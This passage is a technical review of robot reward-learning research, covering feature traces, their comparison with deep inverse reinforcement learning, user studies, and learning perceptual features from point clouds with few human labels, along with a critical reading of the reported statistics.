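| 0 to 9 | 9, 6, 3, 0: loss 0.15 | 9, 9, 0, 0: loss 1.39 |

On the scale from 0 to 1, the cliff has the lower loss, even though it leaves two of the six pairs unordered. If the network could give each state in a 39-state trace any value on that scale, the lowest loss would put the first 15 states at 1, the last 15 at 0, and the whole drop in the nine between. On a steady 30 cm sweep away from the laptop, that means a full penalty out to 11 cm and none beyond 19 cm, whereas the feature the person had in mind fades evenly out to 30 cm.

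A small network trained briefly on many traces will be smoother than this. The 2022 paper also lets φ take any non-negative value, which removes the cap in the definition and favours the even slope. But the researchers still rescaled the output after every pass through the data, and they don't specify whether they computed the loss on the rescaled values.

With or without the cap, a trace fixes only the order of the states along it, so any feature that ranks them in the same order fits the trace. The shape the robot learns depends partly on the loss and the network, and partly on how many states it recorded on each part of the movement. A person who lingers above the keyboard may therefore teach a slightly different feature from one who moves away quickly. The reward weight cannot correct the shape, because it multiplies the whole feature by one number. The shape makes little difference when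 the robot chooses between a path straight over the laptop and one half a metre away, but it can decide the choice between paths at 15 and 25 cm.

The ties between two starts or two ends affect training less than the ordered pairs do. Giving two starts values of 0 and 1 raises the loss of that pair by only 0.12, while separating an ordered pair by the same amount lowers its loss by 0.38. There are also 82 ordered pairs for every tie. Training could therefore learn a function that gives different traces quite different starting values. To prevent this, the researchers put each tie into the data five times and multiplied the loss on ties by ten.

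### Traces that start halfway

Some features have no steady path from their highest value to their lowest. Bobu and colleagues tried one whose value is high directly above either of two objects and somewhat lower in the gap between them. To teach the gap, the person has to start a trace there, where the feature is only partly expressed. The usual tie between starting states would then wrongly give that state the same value as one directly above an object.

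She can therefore rate how strongly the feature is expressed at the start or end of a trace, from 0 to 10 in the 2021 paper and as a percentage in the 2022 one. If she rates a start at 5 out of 10, the robot adds half the feature's range to that state's value during training, and the sum is trained to match the values at other starts. The two match when the state's own value is halfway up the scale. At the end of a trace, the robot subtracts the rated share instead. She has to give some numbers, which traces were meant to avoid, but at most two per trace.

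### Getting features from demonstrations alone

An older line of work tries to find the missing features from demonstrations alone. Levine, Popović and Koltun's 2010 method starts with simple integer-valued components written by a designer and joins them into logical conjunctions. From "squares to the laptop" and "cups in hand", for example, it could build "within two squares of the laptop and holding a cup". *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* reports that the method works well in worlds with discrete states but does not suit continuous ones, such as the positions of an arm. The method also works only if conjunctions can express the reward and the designer has supplied the necessary components. It cannot build a feature about the laptop, for example, if none of the components involve the laptop.

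Later methods need less from the designer. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) generates candidate features as polynomials of the state variables and keeps those whose totals over a trajectory correlate with the trajectory's probability. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) uses only the states an expert visited and aims for a reward with a small number of explicit terms. *GRACE*, by Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, uses a language model to write the reward as a program and an evolutionary search to improve it. Deep IRL needs the least because it has no feature list.

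None of these methods removes an ambiguity in the demonstrations themselves. A demonstration results from what the person cares about and from how much she cares about each thing, and the robot sees only the outcome. Suppose that two people each demonstrate a path that passes a laptop at 20 cm. The first would like 30 cm, but not enough to go the long way round. The second is content with 20 cm and would accept a much longer detour to get it. If d is the clearance in metres and the detour costs 5d², their costs could be

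2 · max(0.3 − d, 0) + 5d²  and  4 · max(0.2 − d, 0) + 5d²

Both are lowest at d = 0.2, so the two people give the same demonstrations. In a roomier kitchen, where the detour penalty is only 2d², the first person wants the robot to pass at 30 cm and the second still wants 20 cm. A robot that learned from the demonstrations alone can't tell which distance to keep. Enough demonstrations in enough different rooms would show which distance each person wants, which is why deep IRL needs so much varied data. One feature trace from each person would also show this, since the first person's ends at 30 cm and the second's at 20 cm.

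Traces also cover states that good demonstrations avoid. A person who wants to protect her laptop won't demonstrate carrying coffee over it, so a robot that learns only from demonstrations has to estimate how bad that would be without data from those states. Every trace for this feature starts with the coffee above the laptop. A trace also compares the individual states along it, whereas a demonstration is evidence about the total reward of a whole path.

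Traces cannot fully replace demonstrations or pushes, because they contain no information about weights. For a robot that starts with no features, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* has the person teach each feature with traces and then give a few demonstrations, from which maximum entropy IRL sets the weights. This takes less data, but the person has to know which features matter before she starts. By contrast, someone giving a demonstration can hold a cup correctly without ever having thought about why she holds it that way.

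### Does the person know what is missing?

Bobu and colleagues reason that the robot asks for traces only after the person has pushed it, so it is fair to assume that she knows what she was correcting. That seems right for a cup above a laptop, but she may not be able to single out the feature the robot will need in later tasks. If her real worry is liquid near electronics, traces around the laptop teach the robot about the laptop but not the phone beside it, and she would find that out only when the robot carried a cup over the phone.

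The researchers told participants in their user study which features to teach, so the study does not show whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, as they would after spontaneously pushing the robot. The researchers say this still needs to be tested.

### Can she express it as a steady movement?

Small wobbles in a trace do little harm. If the person's hand briefly drifts back towards the laptop, some pairs get the wrong label, but the correct pairs outnumber them, and the loss treats labels as probable rather than certain. The serious difficulties come from features that have no obvious direction of movement, and the researchers name three.

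Comfort is the most abstract of these features. To start a trace, the person would have to put the arm in the most uncomfortable state, and she may not know what that is. Her discomfort might come from the arm's height, its closeness to her face, or the way it moves behind her back. She could give separate traces for each of these, but then she would have to do the hard part herself, which is breaking comfort down into features.

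With a hard constraint, such as never holding a cup above a stack of papers, all states inside the boundary are equally forbidden and all states outside it are equally fine. The definition of a trace allows this, since it only requires that the feature never rise, but the loss labels every earlier state as strictly higher than every later one. If the cap on φ is in force, the network also tends to put its drop near the middle of the trace rather than at the edge of the papers. A person who crosses the edge a quarter of the way along would then teach the robot to avoid a strip of bare table as well. She can reduce the error with short traces that start just inside the edge and end just outside, but these are fiddly to record, and the researchers expect people to find constraints cumbersome to teach. Even a perfectly learned constraint is only one term in a weighted sum, so the robot will cross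 the papers whenever a detour would lower the reward by more than the penalty does.

Slowing down near objects is awkward to teach for a different reason. In the experiments, the network's input included positions or the orientation of the robot's hand, but not speed, so even with good traces the network could not distinguish a fast cup from a slow one in the same place. Adding speed to the input would make the feature learnable in principle, but the person would need to give two kinds of traces, because the feature's value falls both when the arm slows down beside the object and when it moves away at full speed. Each trace would have to start with the arm already moving fast next to something fragile.

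### Do the traces cover enough of the space?

Giving the same trace ten times teaches the network no more than giving it once. The network can use any regularity in the traces to get the order right, including ones the person never intended. If she lifts the arm a little every time she moves it away from the laptop, height explains the order of the states as well as distance does, and the robot may learn to carry cups high. Traces can therefore have the same ambiguity as the pushes they were meant to clarify. Sweeping in several directions, at several heights and sometimes downwards separates height from distance.

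The laptop's position is easier to overlook. If the laptop stays in one place throughout the lesson, its coordinates never change, and a feature that measures distance from a fixed spot on the table fits the traces perfectly. To teach a feature that follows the laptop, the person has to move the laptop between traces and start the next trace from its new position. For this case the researchers collected a pool of 40 traces, twice as many as for a stationary laptop.

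The arm also creates correlations, since the elbow and wrist move whenever the hand does. Because of such correlations, the researchers trained each feature on positions alone or orientations alone. A designer who knows the feature is about distance can choose in advance, but a robot in someone's kitchen would have to ask that person or try both. To try both automatically, the researchers trained a network on each kind of input with half the traces and kept the one that did better on the other half. This method picked the right kind about 85% of the time.

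The robot could help choose traces that cover the space. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* suggests training several networks on the same traces and asking for the next trace from a state on which they disagree. In the laptop example, a network that had learned height and one that had learned distance would disagree about a cup held low and far away, and a trace from there would distinguish between them. The person would no longer have to guess which movements are informative, though she might not understand why the robot asked for that trace.

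The published procedure also has no step for checking the learned feature. The robot adds it after N traces, whatever the network has learned. The researchers propose two checks for future work. The robot could estimate its confidence in the original push again with the new feature included, and reject the feature if β̂ stays low. Or it could show the person the feature, or a path planned with it, and let her decide. The first check requires no effort from her, but it could accept a wrong feature that still explains this one push, such as one based on the spot on the table where the laptop was that day.

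## Feature traces against full demonstrations: the evidence

Researchers can check whether a robot has learned the right feature by defining that feature in advance. Bobu and colleagues wrote formulas for six features, taught each one to a robot arm with traces alone, and measured how far each learned feature was from its formula. They then built rewards on the learned features and compared them with rewards that deep IRL had learned from full demonstrations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* adds harder tests, in which the robot starts with no features.

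### How well an expert can teach a feature

In the first tests, an expert who knew how the algorithm worked moved a real arm with seven joints.

| Feature | What the formula measures | Traces collected |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Height of the robot's hand above the table | 20 |
| Cup angle | How far the cup is from upright | 20 |
| Laptop | Horizontal closeness to the laptop, fading to zero at 30 cm | 20 |
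| Moved laptop | The same, with the laptop in a place where it never stood during teaching | 40 |
| Person | Horizontal closeness to a person, fading to zero at 90 cm in front and 30 cm to the side | 20 |
| Two objects | Closeness to either of two objects and, more weakly, to the gap between them | 40 |

The researchers trained each feature on up to ten traces drawn at random from its pool, with ten draws for each number of traces. They tested the learned features on 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. They measured the mean squared error between the learned and true values and divided it by the error of an untrained network, so an untrained network scores 1 and a perfect feature scores 0.

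With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones. For the two objects, the network learned the general shape but missed the detail. Learned features had far lower error than untrained networks (F(1,113) = 372, p < 0.0001), and error fell with more traces (F(8,526) = 21.1, p < 0.0001). Four traces were enough to teach the table and laptop features well.

Beating an untrained network is weak evidence that the robot learned the feature the expert was teaching. A function that returned the feature's true average everywhere would normally beat it too, even though its output wouldn't depend on where the laptop is. The fall in error with more traces is better evidence.

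Bobu and colleagues also found that results varied less from draw to draw as the number of traces grew (F(8,45) = 3.1, p = 0.0072). They take this to mean that the method becomes less sensitive to the particular traces it gets. Part of the effect comes from the design, however, because larger draws from the same pool overlap more, and draws that overlap more will give more similar features under any method. Two random draws of ten traces from a pool of twenty share five on average, while two draws of two traces usually share none.

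### Positions or orientations, but not both

The angles of the seven joints and the coordinates of two objects, 13 numbers in all, fully describe the scene, so in principle a network could work out anything else it needs. It learned better when the researchers calculated the position and orientation of every joint beforehand, but this produced up to 97 numbers, most of them redundant. With so few traces, the network often relied on coincidental correlations among these numbers.

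The researchers cut the list to 36 numbers, made up of 27 coordinates for the joints and objects and nine numbers for the orientation of the hand. Training on all 36 still gave higher errors than training on positions or orientation alone, for every feature and every number of traces. The increase in error was largest for the person and moved-laptop features. The main results come from networks trained on either positions or orientation.

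Automatically choosing between positions and orientation solved the problem for those two features on average, but it made the results more variable because a wrong choice makes the feature worse. For the two objects, the researchers shortened the list to the nine coordinates of the hand and the objects, and the network recovered the detail it had missed. The traces had contained enough information, but the redundant coordinates had obscured it.

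### Against deep IRL, with one feature missing

The comparison with deep IRL used three tasks. The robot lacked the laptop feature in one, the table feature in another and the person feature in the third. In each task it already had the cup angle feature and one relevant feature. The true reward penalised the known relevant feature and the missing one with a weight of 10 each. It gave the cup angle a weight of 0, to test whether the methods would learn to ignore it.

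The researchers tried to give deep IRL a fair chance. They gave its network the known features as well as the 27 coordinates. For each task, they recorded 20 demonstrations on the real arm, some about the missing feature, some about the known one and some about both, with varied starts and goals. A few of the laptop demonstrations began directly above the laptop, so deep IRL had some data on states that an ordinary demonstration would avoid.

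They trained deep IRL on up to ten demonstrations, and the trace method on up to ten traces plus pushes to set the weights. They then rescaled every reward to run from 0 to 1, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change which path is best. Finally, they compared each learned reward with the true one across the 10,000 test states.

Rewards based on traces were closer to the true reward than those from deep IRL at every amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). Their error kept falling as the number of traces grew, while deep IRL's error did not fall steadily with more demonstrations. Deep IRL learned roughly where the laptop or the person was, but not how to trade that off against the other feature. Its results also depended more on which demonstrations it received (F(1,4) = 12.1, p = 0.0254), though this test used only six numbers, one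 for each method in each task.

To see how the rewards affected the robot's movements, the researchers trained each method on ten traces or ten demonstrations. A planner then found the best path under each learned reward for 100 random pairs of start and goal. The researchers scored these paths with the true reward and divided each score by the score of the best possible path. All the scores are penalties, so a ratio of 1.5 means the path incurred 50% more penalty than the best possible path. Paths planned with the trace-based rewards had ratios closer to 1 (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001).

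This advantage is much smaller than the one in reward error. The choice of method explains about 36% of the variation in reward error but about 2.5% of the variation in the paths, once the other factors in each test are set aside. For a test of this kind, that share is F divided by the sum of F and the second number in the brackets. The figure for paths is lower partly because some start and goal pairs are harder than others, and partly because a planned path passes through only a small part of the arm's reach, so errors elsewhere do not affect it. A person watching the robot might notice less difference between the methods than the reward errors suggest.

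The p-value for the paths probably overstates the evidence as well. The 600 paths appear to come from six trained rewards, one for each method in each task. The test treats the 100 paths from each reward as independent observations, although training on a different set of ten demonstrations could have changed all of them.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* adds a third measure. The researchers generated 100 paths that were optimal under the true reward. For each learned reward, they fitted the best β and calculated how probable those paths were under the noisily rational model. The paths were more probable under the trace-based rewards.

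The setup gave traces an important advantage, because the true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features that the robot knew or that the expert taught. The trace method therefore started with the correct form of reward, while deep IRL had to search among all the functions its network could represent. A preference that is not a sum of separate features, such as keeping away from the laptop only when the cup is full, would have been a harder test for traces.

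### Twelve people and a simulated arm

The user study tested whether people unfamiliar with the algorithm could also teach features. Twelve people from the campus took part. Eleven were men, and all were aged 18 to 30 with technical backgrounds. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse instead of guiding a real one.

Before the study, participants received a video and a manual with examples of good and bad traces. In a ten-minute practice phase, each gave ten traces to teach the robot about closeness to a person. The researchers then showed them what the robot had learned and explained how they could have taught it better. All twelve participants declined a second try. They then gave ten traces for each of three features (table, laptop and person), with no feedback until the end.

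For comparison, the researchers recorded 20 traces per feature in the simulator themselves. They drew twelve sets of ten traces from these, choosing sets that gave errors similar to those on the real arm. They also included twelve untrained networks per feature.

The features that participants taught had errors much closer to those of the experts' features than to those of the untrained networks (F(2,103) = 132.8, p < 0.0001 for the overall difference). The difference between participants and experts was not significant (p = 0.0964), but that does not show that novices teach as well as experts, and the researchers say they expect some loss of quality. The expert standard also has a weakness, because its twelve sets do not represent twelve independent experts. The sets overlap, and the researchers selected them to match a given level of error.

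Participants answered eight questions on a seven-point scale after teaching the robot, then the same eight and three more after seeing what it had learned. Their answers generally suggested that they could think of traces to give, understood what the traces did and had taught successfully. Seeing the learned features made them more confident. The evidence that teaching took little effort was weaker, and several participants blamed the mouse. One wrote, "I know what it wants, but the interface makes it difficult". The researchers also warn that study participants may be inclined to answer positively.

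Participants who had taught all three features better than average were more certain, before seeing the results, that the robot had learned the right feature (p = 0.001). They were also more inclined to think they had succeeded (p = 0.0203) and found teaching easier (p = 0.0202). With eight questions, the usual correction for multiple tests requires a p-value below about 0.006, and only the finding on certainty meets that threshold. If that finding holds up, a robot could roughly check a new feature by asking the person how sure she is that the lesson worked.

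The researchers then built rewards on the features participants had taught and compared them with deep IRL on the three tasks with one missing feature. Deep IRL again learned from the expert's demonstrations on the real arm, which gave it an advantage. The trace-based rewards were still much closer to the true rewards (F(1,62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001).

Experts supplied the pushes that set the weights, because pushing a simulated arm with a mouse would have been very difficult. Participants did not have to work out which feature was missing, so the study tested only one step of the procedure. An expert also gave the demonstrations. Novices would presumably have given worse ones, so using novices for both methods might have favoured traces even more.

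### Learning the whole reward from scratch

The 2022 experiments also tested the version of the method that starts with no features and sets the weights from a few demonstrations. The true reward depended on the table feature alone, equally on the table and laptop features, or equally on the table, laptop and person features. Deep IRL learned from the 27 coordinates, this time without any known features.

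The researchers gave deep IRL up to 10, 20 and 30 demonstrations for the three rewards. The trace method received up to ten traces per feature, plus one, two and three demonstrations respectively. When an expert taught, the trace method's rewards had lower error overall than deep IRL's (F(1,535) = 148.8, p < 0.0001). Deep IRL eventually learned the one-feature reward well but did worse on the other two.

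On the planned paths, the difference between the methods was not significant across all three rewards. The researchers suspected that the one-feature reward was hiding a difference, so they tested again without it, and the trace method did significantly better. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* reports F(1,397) = 5.75 and p = 0.0097 for this second test, but that F corresponds to a p of about 0.017. Both p-values are below 0.05. However, the choice of method explains only about 1.4% of the variation here, and the researchers chose this test after the full one showed no significant difference.

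With the features that the twelve participants taught in the simulator, the trace method no longer reliably beat deep IRL, and the choice of method had no statistically significant effect on reward error.

Errors in the features help explain this. Suppose a reward has two features, each with a weight of 10, and a novice teaches one of them with a mean squared error of 0.02. This adds 10² × 0.02 = 2 to the mean squared error of the reward. If the robot already knows the other feature exactly, as in the tasks with one missing feature, the total is 2. If the novice has to teach both this accurately, and the two errors are independent and average zero, the total is 4.

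The researchers blame the simulator, because distances in three dimensions are hard to judge on a flat screen. They also point out that deep IRL again had an expert's demonstrations from the real arm, and they expect traces to do better when people can hold the robot. Both explanations are plausible but untested in this setting.

### What the traces cost

Bobu and colleagues claim that traces reduce sample complexity, the amount of data a method needs to reach a given quality. The table uses their reported average lengths to calculate the most data each method received. It leaves out the pushes that set the weights when one feature was missing.

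| What the robot had to learn | Deep IRL | States | Trace method | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | 10 demonstrations | 610 | 10 traces | 310 or 390 |
| Whole reward, one feature | 10 demonstrations | 640 | 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 374 |
| Whole reward, two features | 20 demonstrations | 1,280 | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 748 |
| Whole reward, three features | 30 demonstrations | 1,920 | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations | 1,122 |

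The first row has two totals because Bobu and colleagues reported traces averaging 39 states in 2021 and 31 in 2022. The reward error statistics are identical in both papers, so they probably describe the same experiment.

Teaching the whole reward with traces took about 42% fewer states but 10% more separate movements. Which of these matters more depends on what people find tiring. Someone who finds it tedious to position the arm at the start of each movement would gain nothing from traces, but someone who struggles to guide the arm smoothly through a whole task might prefer them.

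The table also counts the same traces more than once. A person who wanted all three rewards could teach each feature once and reuse it, which would take 30 traces and six demonstrations, or about 1,310 states. Deep IRL would need 60 demonstrations, or 3,840 states, to learn the three rewards separately. Reuse may be the best argument for traces, but it works only if the features are good enough to carry over to new tasks.

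Teaching time is harder to assess. The researchers report only one duration, the ten minutes of practice. They do not say how long participants took to record 30 traces, how often participants discarded a trace with the simulator's button, or how long an expert needed for a demonstration. Teaching time cannot be estimated from the number of states either, because the researchers do not say how often the robot recorded a state.

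When an expert supplied the data, the trace method learned more accurate rewards than deep IRL from fewer states whenever more than one feature mattered, so the claim about sample complexity holds within the range tested. How much data the method saves is unknown, because the researchers gave deep IRL at most ten demonstrations per feature and it did not catch up on the harder rewards. They acknowledge that deep IRL's sensitivity to particular demonstrations might disappear with more data. For novices, there is evidence of an advantage only when a single feature is missing and an expert sets its weight.

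Deep IRL was also the only strong baseline. The researchers tried a simpler version of maximum entropy IRL, which learned weights for up to ten random, untrained features, but it did consistently worse. They did not test other ways of learning from little data, such as asking people to compare pairs of paths.

### Tests since then

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the comparison with novices guiding a real arm, or against a stronger baseline than deep IRL. Later work has mostly changed how people give traces or what the network receives as input.

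*Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface in which a person moves a virtual robot instead of a physical one. The group, part of the Parasol Lab at the University of Illinois, reports comparable results for demonstrations on the physical robot and in extended reality. The lab's page *Immersive HRI* describes using the interface with feature traces. A virtual arm suits traces particularly well because a trace has to start in a bad state, such as a cup of coffee held over a laptop, and the person can show that state without using a real cup or laptop.

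*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) includes a study in which participants taught a robot their own preferences by answering questions rather than giving traces. They answered 100 questions about each of two features, distance from a person and distance from a stove, and judged how well the results of 25, 50 and 100 answers matched what they wanted. Because the preferences were their own, there was no true feature to measure the results against.

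*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* comes closest to a repetition, using the 2021 method as its baseline. The researchers made the traces themselves and ran each test with five random seeds. They did not include deep IRL and left a user study for later. When the only feature to learn was avoiding a laptop, the 2021 network and three new ones all learned it from traces of the robot's movement. This supports the original result for one of the easiest features.

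The researchers then put a cup next to the laptop. The robot did not need to avoid the cup, but every trace that moved the arm away from the laptop also moved it away from the cup, so all four networks learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood. When the researchers moved the laptop instead of the arm, one of the new networks learned roughly the right feature, but the 2021 network did not.

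In the last test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The researchers gave ordinary traces with an open cup, and traces with a closed cup along which the feature should stay constant. Two of the new networks came close to the correct answer for the closed cup, which was zero everywhere. The 2021 network learned the same feature for both cups because its input did not include whether the cup was open.

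## Learning a feature from raw sensor data with few human labels

In the experiments with feature traces, the robot's network received the positions of the arm and the objects as numbers, but a robot in someone's kitchen has to work from a camera. A depth camera produces a point cloud, a set of often thousands of points on the surfaces it can see, so the far side of every object is missing. A network can learn a feature such as "the mug is near the can" directly from point clouds, but the methods available in 2022 needed tens of thousands of labelled examples, far more than one person will provide. Older systems first estimate where each object is and then learn from the estimates, which takes less data, but the estimates go wrong when one object partly hides another or when the object is new to the robot.

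Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid both problems in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*. In their method, Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping (PCB), a person uses a simulator to teach the robot a "concept", the paper's term for a feature whose value lies between 0 and 1. The robot then uses the learned concept to label many simulated point clouds.

### From poses to point clouds

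A simulator stores each object's exact pose (its position and orientation) and its bounding box, which shows how much space the object takes up. Bobu and colleagues call this privileged information because the robot has it during training but not afterwards.

The simulator places two objects in a scene, and the person says whether the feature is present (1) or absent (0). A small network, the pose network, learns to predict her answers from the privileged information. The simulator then generates 80,000 new scenes with different objects, poses and camera positions, and the pose network labels all of them. The simulator also computes the point cloud that a camera would record in each scene. A separate network, the point-cloud network, learns to predict the labels from the point clouds alone, and the real robot uses this network.

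The method relies on a label applying to a scene however the scene is represented. If the mug is near the can, "near" is the right label for both the objects' poses and the point cloud.

If the person answers 500 questions, the robot gets 80,000 / 500 = 160 labels per answer. It gets 800 per answer with 100 answers and 80 with 1,000. Bobu and colleagues report that an expert can answer 100 questions in two minutes, so 500 answers take ten minutes. Labelling all 80,000 scenes by hand at that speed would take almost 27 hours.

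The 80,000 labels add no information about what the person means by "near" beyond her 500 answers. They train the point-cloud network to recognize that meaning in camera data, across different objects and angles. The simulator can generate this training data without her help, so she only has to teach what she means by "near".

Instead of asking the questions, a designer could write a formula that computes the feature from the poses. Bobu and colleagues argue that this is hard and slow even for an expert, and practically impossible for an untrained user. However, they had to write formulas for all the features in their own experiments to score the results, and each formula is based on an angle, a distance or an overlap. The method would be more useful for features that people recognise but can't easily define, such as a tidy place setting, but the experiments included none of these.

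### What the robot asks, and why random scenes teach little

PCB can use three kinds of human input. In a demonstration query, the robot chooses the objects, and the person arranges them to show the feature, or its absence, and labels the result. In a label query, the robot creates the whole scene and the person only answers yes or no. A feature query asks about the inputs to the pose network. (In the phrase "feature query", a feature is one of those inputs, not a term in the reward.)

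Bobu and colleagues used three feature queries: whether the concept concerns a single object, whether it depends on the objects' absolute or relative poses, and whether the objects' sizes matter. "Above" concerns two objects and depends on their relative pose but not their sizes, so the robot discards the absolute poses and the bounding boxes. For "upright", it discards everything about the other object. Redundant inputs also caused trouble in the experiments with feature traces, where the researchers removed them by hand. With feature queries, a person can remove them by answering these questions, without knowing what an input vector is.

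Label queries are quick to answer, but the robot has to choose useful scenes because random ones often contain few positive examples. The feature "above", for instance, depends on the angle between the vertical and the line joining the two objects. Its value is highest when one object is directly over the other and falls to zero at 45 degrees. Suppose the simulator puts the moving object in a random direction from the fixed one, and the person says yes when it is within 22.5 degrees of straight up. Only 3.8% of directions qualify, so 100 random scenes would contain about four examples of "above", and a network that always predicted no would be right 96% of the time without learning the feature. In the experiments, random scenes gave an average of about 8 positive examples per 100 negative ones for seven of the nine features.

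The robot can choose a scene in three ways:

- **Random.** It draws new objects and poses, which explores scenes it has not tried.
- **Confusion.** It searches for the scene where the pose network's output is closest to 0.5, meaning that the network is least sure of the answer. For "above", this is a scene at the edge of the region that the network currently counts as above. With only four positive examples, that edge may be far from the true one.
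- **Augment.** It takes a scene that the person has already labelled, from whichever answer is rarer, and changes it slightly. If she said yes to a can 10 degrees off the vertical, a can at 15 degrees will probably get a yes too, and one at 25 degrees will show where her idea of "above" ends.

The robot asks for labels in batches of 100 and retrains the pose network after each batch. A person teaching the point-cloud network directly would have to wait too long between batches because it trains more slowly.

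### The experiments

Bobu and colleagues tested nine features. For six of them, the network also has to recognise which way an object is facing, such as which end of a hammer is the front.

| Feature | What the formula measures | Learned directly from labelled point clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Above | Angle between the vertical and the line joining the objects | Up to about 70% correct |
| Above (by overlap) | Overlap of the two bounding boxes, seen from overhead | Up to about 70% |
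| Near | Closeness, fading to zero at 30 cm | Up to about 70% |
| Upright | Tilt of the moving object | No better than chance |
| Aligned horizontally, aligned vertically | Angle between the matching axes of the two objects | No better than chance |
| Front, top | Angle between the fixed object's front or top and the direction to the moving object | No better than chance |
| Forward | The same angle as for front, without the cut-off at 45 degrees | No better than chance |

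The last column shows the baseline, a point-cloud network trained only on the person's labels. The test set contained 20,000 scenes, half of them with the feature, so guessing would be 50% accurate. With PCB, the point-cloud network classified at least 80% of the scenes correctly for most features after 500 queries.

This comparison favours PCB, which used feature queries and carefully chosen label queries, while the baseline received random scenes because it trained too slowly for anything else. In a fairer test in an appendix, both methods learned from the same balanced sets of demonstration queries. The baseline reached about 80% on the three position features but did barely better than chance on the other six. PCB reached 80% in most cases after 200 queries. Better queries therefore explain some of PCB's advantage on the position features but very little on the other six, where the baseline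 had too few examples to learn, for example, what the front of a hammer looks like.

To carry out a task, a robot has to find a scene in which the feature is high, which is harder than classifying scenes. Bobu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 scenes in which the feature was absent. A search procedure moved one object to wherever the learned feature's output was highest, and they then used the true formula to check whether the feature was present. PCB succeeded more than half the time for most features, while several baseline features succeeded barely 10% of the time.

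A feature that is right on 80% of test scenes can therefore lead the robot to the wrong place far more than 20% of the time. One likely reason is that the search looks for the highest output anywhere, including places where the network is wrong. These tests also used only one arbitrarily chosen random seed, so the results do not show how much the accuracy varies between training runs.

When the pose network was tested on its own, feature queries sped up learning for all nine features. Balanced demonstration queries beat random label queries except on "near" and "forward", where random scenes already contained plenty of positive examples. Among the ways of choosing label queries, a mixture of random and confusion queries did best overall, and augment queries helped most when there were few labels.

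Bobu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations might shorten the teaching, because accuracy levelled off after 200 to 300 of them when the robot also used feature queries. But their timings do not show that demonstrations are faster than well-chosen label queries. An expert needed ten minutes to give 100 demonstrations, so 200 to 300 would take 20 to 30 minutes, compared with ten minutes for 500 labels.

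The March 2022 preprint reports no test with human participants, and its only human measurements are the expert's timings. A program computed the answers from the formulas and simulated demonstrations by drawing equal numbers of positive and negative scenes. To imitate mistakes, the researchers flipped a share of the answers at random. In most cases, the pose network still worked with 1% to 10% of answers flipped, but it did much worse at 25%.

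They acknowledge that random flips may be a poor model of human error. People also make consistent mistakes. Someone who looks at a simulated scene from one side may repeatedly say that a cup is above a can when it is hovering behind the can. The network will learn this mistake as part of the feature, and more answers from the same viewpoint will reinforce it.

The researchers also ran the learned features on a real seven-joint Franka Panda arm. The user chose a feature, other software separated the objects in the camera's view, and the user picked one to move. A search then found a pose for that object that gave the learned feature a high value. Bobu and colleagues say this worked for finding positions, even with objects the system had never seen, but they give no success rate. The search ignored which poses the arm could reach.

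### What the point-cloud network inherits

The point-cloud network learns from the pose network's labels rather than from the person, so it copies the pose network's mistakes. A large data set can average out random label errors, but the pose network always makes the same mistake in the same pose, so the point-cloud network can learn those mistakes as reliably as the correct labels.

Rare features make the pose network's positive labels less reliable. Suppose the network is right in 90% of scenes with the feature and 90% of scenes without it. At 8 positive scenes per 100 negative ones, about 5,900 of the 80,000 random scenes have the feature, and the network labels about 5,300 of them correctly. It also labels about 7,400 of the 74,100 scenes without the feature as positive, so more than half of its positive labels would be wrong. Most of these errors probably lie close to the edge of the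 feature, where they do the least harm, and the point-cloud network's test results show that it can learn despite them. The robot could reduce them by sampling extra training scenes near the person's positive examples, as it does for augment queries.

Yes-or-no answers also affect the shape of the feature. The pose network learns how likely the person is to say yes. If she always says that a mug is near when it is within 15 cm and not near when it is farther away, the output will be close to 1 at 5 cm and 10 cm, and close to 0 at 20 cm and 60 cm. The robot then has little reason to prefer 60 cm to 20 cm when it carries coffee past a laptop. A feature trace, unlike yes-or-no labels, ranks those positions. Asking more questions will help only if her answers vary near 15 cm, in which case the output changes more gradually with distance.

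PCB can only learn features that depend on what the simulator stores. A cup's pose and bounding box don't determine whether it is full or hot, so the pose network could not learn either feature from any number of answers. Bobu and colleagues argue that the method extends to any feature for which training can supply the right privileged information. For example, they suggest teaching an acceptable speed for moving objects by giving the pose network poses from two successive moments. This would avoid the awkward traces that a speed feature otherwise needs.

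Someone also has to prepare the object models. The researchers used models of mugs, hammers, teapots and similar items that already shared a scale and alignment, so that "the x-axis of the hammer" always pointed the same way. Otherwise, the angles in the privileged information would mean something different for each object. The count of human answers does not include this work, but a user would need it done to teach a feature about an unusual object.

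PCB does not detect when a feature is missing. The person has to notice this, decide to teach and know what she is teaching. The confidence estimates used with pushes could trigger the teaching, but Bobu and colleagues did not combine them with PCB. They suggest showing the person examples of the feature as the robot currently understands it, so that she can choose what to teach next.

### Pretrained models as the source of labels

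Since 2022, researchers have increasingly obtained such labels from vision-language models (VLMs), which are trained on images and text and can answer questions about a picture. *SoFar* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label more than 350,000 3D object models from the internet. For each object, GPT-4o wrote descriptions such as "handle" or "pour out" and picked the matching direction from six standard views. A network then learned to predict these directions from a point cloud and a description. The structure is similar to PCB's, with a VLM replacing both the person and the pose network.

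Humans labelled only 208 samples, and these were used to check GPT-4o rather than to teach it. GPT-4o was right on 97.1% of them. At that rate, about 10,000 of the 350,000 3D models would have a wrong direction, which is below the 10% error rate that PCB's pose network could usually tolerate. A robot can use a cup's "top" direction to compute how far the cup is tilting without asking anyone. Like PCB, the method relies on most of the models already being in a standard orientation.

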